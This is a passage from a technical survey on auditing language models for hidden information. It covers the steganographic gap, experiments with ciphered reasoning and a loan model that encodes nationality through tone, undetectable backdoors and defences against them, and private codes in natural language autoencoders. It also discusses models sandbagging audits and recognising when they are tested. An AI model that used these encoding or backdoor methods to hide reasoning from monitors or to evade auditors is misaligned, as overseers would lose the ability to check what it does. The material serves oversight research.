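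H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

and the usable information is the reduction that the evidence makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty under the best method in V that ignores the evidence. V has to include such methods, so evidence can never increase the uncertainty.

Suppose the opponent will either attack or wait, with equal probability. The same encrypted message gives 1 bit to an analyst with the key and 0 bits to an analyst who cannot decipher any of it. It gives 0.53 bits to an analyst who has partly broken the cipher and can name the plan with a justified confidence of 90%.

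If V contains every conceivable method, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear formulas with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the variance. The earlier example of two features stored in one number therefore holds much more usable information for readers who apply the simple rule than for linear readers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about network representations in general, that a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of total information but very little that a given reader can use.

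A labeller that examines one feature at a time can also miss information carried only by a combination of features. Suppose two features are each on half the time, independently, and the later layers trigger a behaviour when exactly one of them is on. Either feature alone gives no information about whether the behaviour will occur, but the two together determine it. The labeller could describe both features correctly without revealing what the pair does.

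Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. If t is the decryption algorithm and V contains ordinary ways of reading text, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

The data-processing inequality still limits what a description can convey about a feature. But a description can be far more useful to a person than the 40 passages behind it, and a better decoder could find concepts in the activations that the usual labellers miss. The subject model's later layers must decode a hidden concept within a few layers of computation, so the weights contain a quick decoder, though it may be hard to recognise.

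Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate for data with many dimensions, such as activations. Xu and colleagues prove that with N examples the error in an estimate of usable information is typically of order 1/√N, so using four times as many examples halves it. Richer sets of methods need more data, because flexible methods can fit chance patterns in the sample. The examples must also be marked for whether the concept is present, so the auditor has to know which concept to measure.

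### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues extend the definition from predictions to decisions. Comparing probabilities across language models is unreliable, and overseers usually care about something simpler, such as accuracy. In their version a reader d gives any kind of response, and a utility function u(y, c) scores response c when the truth is y. The best average score is

U_V(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])],

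and the usable information in a signal Z, for a reader who already has X, is

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the usable information in a signal is the gain in accuracy from seeing it. A message in French has no usable information for readers who understand only English.

To measure hiding, Anwar and colleagues compare two readers. The receiver knows the code. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains, and dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap:

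Δ = I_rec − I_sen and Δ/I_rec = 1 − I_sen/I_rec.

Suppose a signal raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means three quarters of the information the receiver can use is hidden from the sentinel.

The comparison can work even on a code that is perfectly secure in Cachin's statistical sense. The gap depends on how much the message changes the receiver's actions, whatever its length, so a single bit can produce a large gap and a long message that nobody acts on produces none. The auditor must be able to capture the signal, replay it to both readers and score their responses without real-world harm. The signal must also affect those responses during the test.

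### Experiments on written reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried the measure on language models' written reasoning. The models were only weakly capable of steganography, so the researchers hid the information themselves.

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, harder multiple-choice questions and a task of tracking coin flips. The receiver saw this reasoning unaltered, while the sentinel saw it with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the same model was both receiver and sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. With a weaker model as sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the weaker model had more to gain from reading another model's reasoning. The experiment shows that the measure responds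 to a known amount of hiding, but it can't show that the measure would detect an unknown code, because the researchers added the cipher themselves.

Next they trained models to avoid the words "heads" and "tails" while tracking coin flips. One model learned two codewords, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned four, adding "East" and "West" as alternatives. The table shows the results when models with different codewords read each other's reasoning.

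| Codewords the receiver knew | Codewords the sentinel knew | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 points | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 50 points | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 52 points | 0.29 |

The sentinel lacked two codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different, so the number of unknown codewords is a poor measure of how much a sentinel understands. The gap also shrank when a sentinel had more time to reason, and the sentinel worked out the meanings of "Sun" and "Moon" more often.

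In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning, written in a cipher, about programs with a planted flaw that a secret input would trigger. The audit was to recover that input. The gap grew with more training. It was smaller when the sentinels were based on GPT-4.1 than when they were based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family have similarities that make each other's codes easier to read. The strongest available model may therefore not be the best sentinel.

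The choice of task mattered as much as the choice of sentinel. Rot13 doesn't change numerals, so when the researchers left numbers as digits, a sentinel could still find the answers to mathematical questions and the gap stayed near zero. They also asked whether the reasoning in the same texts mentioned being under evaluation. Answering that depends on reading the words, and the gap rose sharply as the researchers enciphered more of them.

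A model can also use a code without being able to say what it stands for. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide them from the summary alone. In the training data, nationality determined the decision. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. An untrained copy of the model could predict the decisions from the summaries as well as the trained one, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. But neither model could name the applicant's nationality, with accuracies of 46% and 44%. A labeller could similarly describe a feature as "negative tone", which would be true, but miss that the model used it as a stand-in for nationality.

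### What the gap misses

Anwar and colleagues prove two limits that would remain even with perfect measurements. They assume that the two readers are equally able apart from the code.

Their first theorem concerns missing context. A hidden bit might mean "do what the headline suggests" or "do the opposite". In a test without the headline, the bit helps neither the receiver nor the sentinel, so the gap between them is zero. With the headline, the receiver can choose correctly every time, and if the sentinel is still guessing between two options, the gap is 50 points. An audit therefore has to reproduce the circumstances the model will meet in use, which could include the model's belief about whether someone is testing it.

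The second theorem shows that for any finite list of audit tasks, some signal with hidden information produces no gap on those tasks but does produce one on another task. The hidden information must be useless for every task on the list, so adding a task can never increase what goes undetected, and a list built around specific dangers can rule out information that would help with them.

The measure can also give false alarms. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver who answers "1" whenever the signal exceeds one half is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel who can only answer "1" is right 50% of the time. Nothing is hidden in the signal, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from the sentinel's inability to use it.

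Poor prompting has a similar effect. An auditor who prompts the sentinel poorly will overestimate hiding, and one who prompts the receiver poorly will underestimate it. A receiver that recognises the audit could also deliberately do badly, but only selectively, since ignoring the signal altogether would look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels and keeping their identities secret to make this harder.

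### The labeller as sentinel

In a labelled network, the signal is an activation and the receiver is the subject model's later layers. The labeller acts as the sentinel, but it needs a way to answer questions, so we assume that a second language model answers them using the labeller's descriptions of the active features.

The auditor picks a task that should depend on the suspected concept. The auditor measures the receiver's gain by running the subject normally and then with the activation swapped for one from an unrelated passage, and measures the sentinel's gain by asking the second model the same questions with and without the descriptions. If the swap reduces the subject's accuracy from 90% to 50%, and the descriptions raise the second model's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 points, as before.

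Much of that gap would probably have causes other than concealment. The swap may disrupt more than the concept in question, and a list of short descriptions is a crude substitute for an activation. Comparing several sentinels would help locate the loss. One could read only the descriptions, another the descriptions and the features' strengths, and a third the whole activation. If adding the strengths closes the gap, the pipeline was discarding useful numbers. If only the third sentinel closes it, the dictionary or the wording of the descriptions lost the concept. For example, if Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle were the sentinel, the gap would be small for the hidden words it could name, however poor the feature descriptions were.

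A gap that persists with every capable sentinel is stronger evidence of a private code, but it wouldn't show that anyone meant to hide the concept or that training pressure favoured hiding it.

### Finding use without a name

The receiver's half of this comparison is useful even without a sentinel, because a hidden concept that matters must change what the subject does. If an auditor edits part of an activation and the subject's behaviour changes, that part may carry something the subject uses, even if no description names it.

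Guo and colleagues use a geometric argument to explain why passages alone can't determine the effect of every edit to a network's activations. Ordinary prompts move an activation only in certain directions. If an edit moves it in a direction outside that range, two networks could respond identically to every observed prompt and still respond quite differently to the edit, so no statistic calculated from those observations can determine the edit's effect. In their tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences among a group's activations span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions in which an edit could move.

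The weights supply what the passages lack. If H is the activation, Δ(H) the edit and F the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the approximate effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each entry of the activation. One backward pass through the network computes it for a prompt, and the same gradient can be used for every feature. The formula treats the network as linear near the activation, so it is less reliable for large edits.

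Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with a linear probe, a formula fitted to predict the output from a feature's activation. They tested four pairs of model and sparse autoencoder, with models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where it changed. The probe was right in only 17% to 35%. A probe can score below 50% by predicting no change, which happens when it reads only the last token and the feature fires earlier.

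Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task hardly changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't measure how common the difference is.

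An auditor could use the same calculation to search for hidden use. The auditor would estimate how removing each feature affects an important decision, then do the same for the remainder e that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, by setting Δ(H) = −e. If a loan decision depended heavily on a feature labelled "plural nouns", or on the remainder, which has no label, the auditor would know where to look but not yet what information was there. The auditor would need to examine individual prompts as well as the average, because a concept that raises some answers and lowers others could have an average effect near zero.

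An unexpected effect also needs controls. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several: an edit that should change nothing, edits of the same size elsewhere, replacement values that occur naturally, and measurements of behaviour that the edit shouldn't affect. Without these, an auditor may mistake general damage to the network for the removal of a concept.

### Descriptions built from effects

A labeller can also work from a feature's effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Gur-Arieh and others (2025), distinguish descriptions that predict which inputs activate a feature from descriptions that predict what the feature contributes to the generated text. The two descriptions of a feature can differ and both be correct. For example, a description of effects could settle what OpenAI's full-stop neuron is for, and it would suit the feature that makes a model write words related to reputation.

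Describing a feature by how editing it changes the subject model's outputs helps when a concept looks like something else on the input side. For example, the model might activate a feature on recipes and use it to make its next answer less truthful. A description based on the passages that activate the feature would mention only recipes, while one based on the edited outputs might mention the change in truthfulness. It would still be a short summary of selected examples, so it could be too broad or leave out an effect that appears in only a few of them. A labeller that changes one feature at a time can also miss the effect of two features that matter only in combination.

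The largest gap is in situations that nobody tests. If the subject uses a concept in one passage in a million, an auditor who runs interventions on 10,000 random passages has about a 1% chance of including one that uses it. The theorem about missing context also applies here, because the concept may have no effect until some other condition holds. Editing a feature strongly enough to force an effect doesn't fully solve this, because edits can still mislead through the dormant and duplicate pathways described earlier.

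### Cryptographic limits on reading the weights

The weights contain the subject's response to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, for some networks, no practical method of analysing the weights can reliably find a hidden behaviour.

The paper describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company is malicious and keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly to get whatever decision it wants. If the bank measures the classifier's accuracy on its own test cases, the classifier will pass.

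One theorem covers a bank that can only submit applications and see decisions. If one-way functions exist, so do secure digital signatures, and the company can use them to plant a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree.

In another theorem, the bank has the complete network and the training data. For certain training methods, no efficient test can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with any useful reliability. This requires the stronger assumption that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve. For one kind of network, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for another they involve finding a hidden pattern in random data. The theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, trained on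 top of random features, and the malicious trainer must control the randomness.

A labeller, a scorer and an auditor who follows fixed rules together form an efficient test. If their descriptions of backdoored networks reliably differed from their descriptions of honest ones, the test would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So no automated labeller, however good, could reliably reveal the backdoor in these networks.

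Bogdanov and colleagues later extended these results to detection tests with unlimited computing power and to networks with many layers, within the restricted class described earlier. Computing power still matters for finding the backdoor's key, as opposed to detecting that a backdoor exists, because an exhaustive search would find the key. They also report that other researchers have extended the results to a class of language models, but only where the honest models also contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language models don't.

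*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can protect themselves from a backdoor without detecting it, when the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear function, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. A user can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. The model never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. No such structure is known for most of what language models do.

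### When a defender can win

An auditor might only need to notice when a model treats an incoming input abnormally, rather than certify the whole model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker chooses an ordinary function f. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker produces a second function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender has a full description of the function.

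The random choice of trigger makes a defence possible. If attackers could choose their own triggers, they could arrange f and f* so that neither looked more normal than the other.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign answers in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best achievable chance of winning is

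max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender learns what a normal function would do from samples of the given function's behaviour, predicts the answer for the suspicious input, and compares. Repeating this on fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes it reliable. By the argument in Christiano and colleagues' proof, a defender facing a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a change to one input in a million wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

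Rarer changes are easier to catch in this game, because the function's behaviour on other inputs is a better guide to what it should have done. But a network with billions of weights typically has a VC dimension of at least that order, so a change would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion to be caught this way. The general method also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that defenders with realistic computing power have an efficient defence for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. They also prove that no such defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size, written as logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the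 same behaviour.

Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. Only about one in a million random inputs reaches a given answer that is 20 tests deep, so a defender can reject any input that goes unusually deep into the tree. This defence examines how the tree reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic. Feature labelling has a similar aim.

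They also give an example, credited to Thomas Read, of a problem a labeller could face. A logical formula is altered so that its output changes on exactly one input, the trigger. In the altered formula, every component still receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight. Someone checking the components one by one for rare events would see nothing unusual, even on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form can expose the rare event, but the defender has to know which form to use.

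### How close ordinary training comes

These limits concern an attacker who can deliberately shape the network. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on training examples. This is much closer to how a concept would arise from data.

Kaneko argues that any training procedure that teaches a model a secret rule from labelled examples is itself a method of learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. So if no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training can't teach it to the attacker's model either.

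To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. The trigger was a large number in one secret position under an easy rule, and depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers under a hard one. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the easy rule with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defenders' models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93. On the hard rule, both sides scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training data, so they had memorised much of it but hadn't learned anything that carried over to new sequences. Three published attacks based on sentence structure, style and word statistics also showed no clear advantage for the attacker.

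The defender in these experiments already had examples labelled by the secret rule, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide such examples. In another experiment, an existing search method produced candidate triggers from the model itself. When the rule required one or two particular phrases, the resulting examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. The defender needed more examples as the number of phrases grew, and at ten phrases most runs failed even with the maximum of 10,000 examples.

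By extension, a concept that a network learned from ordinary data is unlikely to have cryptographic protection, since another network could learn it from similar data. This is an argument by analogy, because Kaneko's theorem covers a yes-or-no rule with known labels, and a concept inside a language model usually comes without such labels. The argument also offers little help to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because a concept can be easy to learn from the right examples and still have no accurate description in a feature dictionary.

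Christiano and colleagues reach a similar view by studying backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated programs, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense that its workings are hard to follow. Their positive results may not carry over to such a model, because training does not select its triggers at random. A defence based on learning has a further weakness, because a similar learning process produced the unwanted behaviour.

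A model's developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game lacks. In their construction, the defender could easily find the trigger if given the original key from which the attacker built the altered function. They suggest that the training record might help in a similar way for a real model, and they call for research on versions of the game in which the defender has that record.

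## Explanations in text that could carry a private code

A feature description is usually too short to hide much. A newer kind of labeller writes up to several hundred tokens about a whole activation, and another model then uses that text to rebuild the activation. The longer text has room for concepts that feature descriptions leave out, but it could also carry a private code, because the two models could come to use words in a way that only they understand. This could happen even if the subject model hides nothing. In the prisoners' problem, the model that writes the text is Alice, the model that rebuilds the activation is Bob, and the person reading the text is Willy.

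### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Both models start as copies of the subject. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and the researchers replace the usual starting vector of a placeholder token in that prompt with the activation h. The verbaliser then writes an explanation z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its state at the last token into an estimate of h.

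Training minimises the average squared error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h),

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, as they do for sparse autoencoders.

An untrained copy of the subject writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and summarised what a language model would most need to track to predict the next token. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after this warm start is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

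After the warm start, the verbaliser no longer has example text to copy. It writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write the explanations that led to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the same explanations. The finished NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

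A penalty keeps the text readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a measure of how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. The measure is relative entropy, which Cachin's theory also uses. Training therefore has to balance better reconstruction against staying close to the original style.

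### A loss that ignores meaning

The reconstruction loss compares vectors and never checks what the text means. Let π be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping the words "recipe" and "contract" throughout. Suppose a new verbaliser applies π to everything it writes, and a new reconstructor undoes π before reading:

AV′(h) = π(AV(h)) and AR′(z) = AR(π⁻¹(z)).

The rebuilt activation is then

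AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

exactly as before. The loss is the same, but a person reading about an activation from a recipe would now be told that it concerns a contract. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a change, so a high score can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

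A private code can develop without either model intending to deceive, because training rewards any convention that the two can use. CycleGAN, an image-processing system, provides a precedent. It converts images from one style to another and back, and training rewards it for recovering the original. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) cites a 2017 finding by Chu and colleagues that CycleGAN learned to hide subtle information in the converted image, which made the original easier to recover.

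Whether an NLA's text makes sense depends heavily on where training starts. In early experiments without the warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. Denamganaï also cites an NLA that other researchers first trained on implausible claims. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

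The penalty discourages a private code but can't distinguish it from an improvement in accuracy. Suppose the verbaliser writes "big" or "large" with equal probability after the warm start, and training then makes the choice depend on a property that half of all activations have. Each word still appears half the time, so someone who sees only the explanations wouldn't notice the change. The penalty compares the old and new verbalisers on the same activation, so it measures the change as one bit. But it would also measure one bit if the verbaliser had instead learned to pick the accurate word from two that were previously equally likely.

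Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training would probably produce steganography under enough optimisation pressure, though they have not seen this in their own warm-started runs.

### Rewriting the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor and measuring how far the FVE fell. If the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text, rewriting that preserves the meaning should lower the FVE only slightly. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points all caused only small drops, which did not grow over training.

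Two other changes, rewriting the explanation to make it coherent and condensing it to two or three sentences, reduced the FVE substantially. The drop may have grown late in training. Both changes remove content, such as contradictory claims, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a loss and don't treat it as clear evidence of a code. It isn't clear evidence against one either, because these changes would also remove a code that relied on odd or contradictory claims.

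*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar pattern in a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructions survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the words that carried the content.

The FVE is an average over many activations, so a small drop doesn't rule out a short hidden message that matters only occasionally. But training for reconstruction gives little reason for such a message to develop, because it would earn almost no reward. This training is more likely to produce codes that noticeably improve reconstruction.

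### What survives a paraphrase

In 2023, before NLAs existed, Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing as a defence by measuring how much hidden information it left in language models' answers. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to devise good codes unaided, so they built the codes themselves. In one, the model opened its answer with one of 16 introductions, each standing for a different message. In another, it worked the message into an invented acronym. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers, many of which came from the stronger GPT-4. Paraphrasing almost always left less than two bits of hidden information per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

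At that rate, an NLA explanation of 500 tokens, or roughly two kilobytes, could still carry about six bits, enough to pick out one of 64 messages. But the figure holds only for the codes they tried, and they warned that advanced models might find better ones. The paraphraser also has to rewrite the text well without being able to read the code and pass it on. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to general requests but did little harm to solutions to mathematics problems.

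Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a wider range of codes. In a variant of their loan experiment, they trained copies of a model to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary, each using one of six codes. Without the code, the financial details allowed only about 70% accuracy. Before paraphrasing, the copies were right every time with all six codes. The table shows their accuracy after a mild paraphrase and after an aggressive one with instructions to disrupt every possible code.

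| What carried the code | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral or a sceptical assessment | 100% | 95% |
| The same facts in a good or bad light | 100% | 100% |

The last two codes survive because their signal is in the meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. The aggressive paraphrase also damaged 16% of a sample of summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Performance after paraphrasing therefore doesn't reliably show whether there was a code, because it can fall when the paraphrase damages the content and hold up when the code survives. The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes. But these codes were planted, and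 codes that arise in training may be messier and easier to break.

An NLA that called every recipe a contract would pass the rewriting test, because a French translation would still mention a contract and the reconstructor would rebuild the activation for a recipe. The small drops in reconstruction that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found are good evidence against a large code in wording, formatting or order, but they can't rule out a code in the meaning. To find a code in the meaning, an auditor has to check the text's claims against known facts or give the text to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser.

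### A reconstructor from outside the pair

Dingeto did both in a small artificial setting. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling the blanks in a template, so Dingeto knew the true content of every activation exactly. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in the explanations and called a claim grounded if changing it made the reconstruction clearly worse. A claim that is grounded but false is the sign of a code, because the reconstructor relies on the wording even though its ordinary meaning is wrong.

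All five standard training runs developed such codes, although the NLAs had first trained on correct descriptions. In the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a detail that the subject had not yet processed when the researchers recorded the activation. The verbaliser had no access to that detail, so the pair was using the spare words to pass other information.

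With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded blanks fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't just less accurate overall. Another independent reconstructor, trained on other phrasings of the same content, gave nearly the same result.

The codes disappeared when Dingeto changed how the subject was trained. Extra predictors, trained along with the subject, kept chosen facts easy to read from its activations, and new NLAs then stated those facts correctly. But a developer has to choose the facts in advance, and the method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New verbalisers for that model stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

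Templates with a few blanks differ greatly from ordinary text, and codes seem much weaker in released NLAs. Denamganaï tested an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B with reconstructors from another family of NLAs. The outside reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one in some tests, which suggests that the Gemma NLA had developed some private conventions.

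### True themes and false details

An NLA's text can also mislead through ordinary errors, which are much better documented than private codes. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, given a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

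The reconstructor helps only weakly in telling true claims from false ones. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but individual results were noisy. On the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although it scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test also missed facts that were certainly in the activation.

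Denamganaï measured how this affects someone who relies on the explanations. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among fluent versions with one or two altered claims. The score was 0 for a judge with mismatched evidence and 100% for a perfect ranking. Judges given the NLA's explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while judges given the transcript scored 92% to 100%. When the task was only to tell which conversation an account described, judges given the Qwen explanations scored 58% to 74%.

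An NLA explanation is far longer than a feature description, but it may reliably convey little more than the topic. An auditor could learn from it that an activation concerns programming, but might not be able to rely on which language it names.

Researchers can reward explanations directly for being true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model check the explanations' claims against the source text and reward accurate ones. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the explanations vague. When they added it only for 50 further steps after the normal 500, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only slightly.

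More training for reconstruction doesn't solve the problem either. In Bazzani and Mossing's work with Qwen3-8B, every measure they tracked improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the subject had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written, possibly because the verbaliser can earn reward by repeating the text that produced the activation. A variant that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the source, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full variant. The copied text is readable and accurate, but an auditor could already find it in the transcript.

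An NLA can also leave out a concept that the subject uses. Denamganaï gave both subjects multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then removed the hint and repeated the questions to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found little improvement on a test about hints, and suggested that the activations might hold little of the information. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that suggestion for the two models tested, and shows that omissions can occur without any concealment.

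### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that an explanation is correct, because a text can identify an activation without describing what it does. In their example, an explanation says that the activation goes with words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, the score does not depend on whether the claim about softening bad news is true. A false account of the activation's purpose would score just as well if it led the reconstructor to the same vector.

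The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and then changed the subject accordingly. They gave the original explanation z and the edited version z′ to the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z), and added it to the subject's activation:

h → h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. The explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the second would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At sufficient strength, the subject stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

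A second experiment avoided naming the desired answer. The subject's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The subject almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and applied the difference, the subject gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The setup was fragile, though, because small details of the prompt changed the subject's answers even without editing.

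These results count against a private code for the words the researchers edited. If the pair had used "reward" in an unrelated sense, replacing the word would probably not have changed the subject's choice in the predicted direction. The edits also test the explanations in a way that reconstruction does not, because a wrong explanation could have predicted a change that did not appear.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but doubt that this shows the explanation correctly described the activation's role. The difference Δ carries the content of the edit, so the subject may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, whether or not the original activation encoded a belief about rewards. To check, one could make the same edit in an explanation of an unrelated activation and see whether the effect is just as strong.

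The same dispute arises over whether a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLA explanations showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern. Hidden beliefs and aims, where auditors would most like to rely on an NLA, are harder to check independently than ordinary behaviour.

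### An audit of a concealed objective

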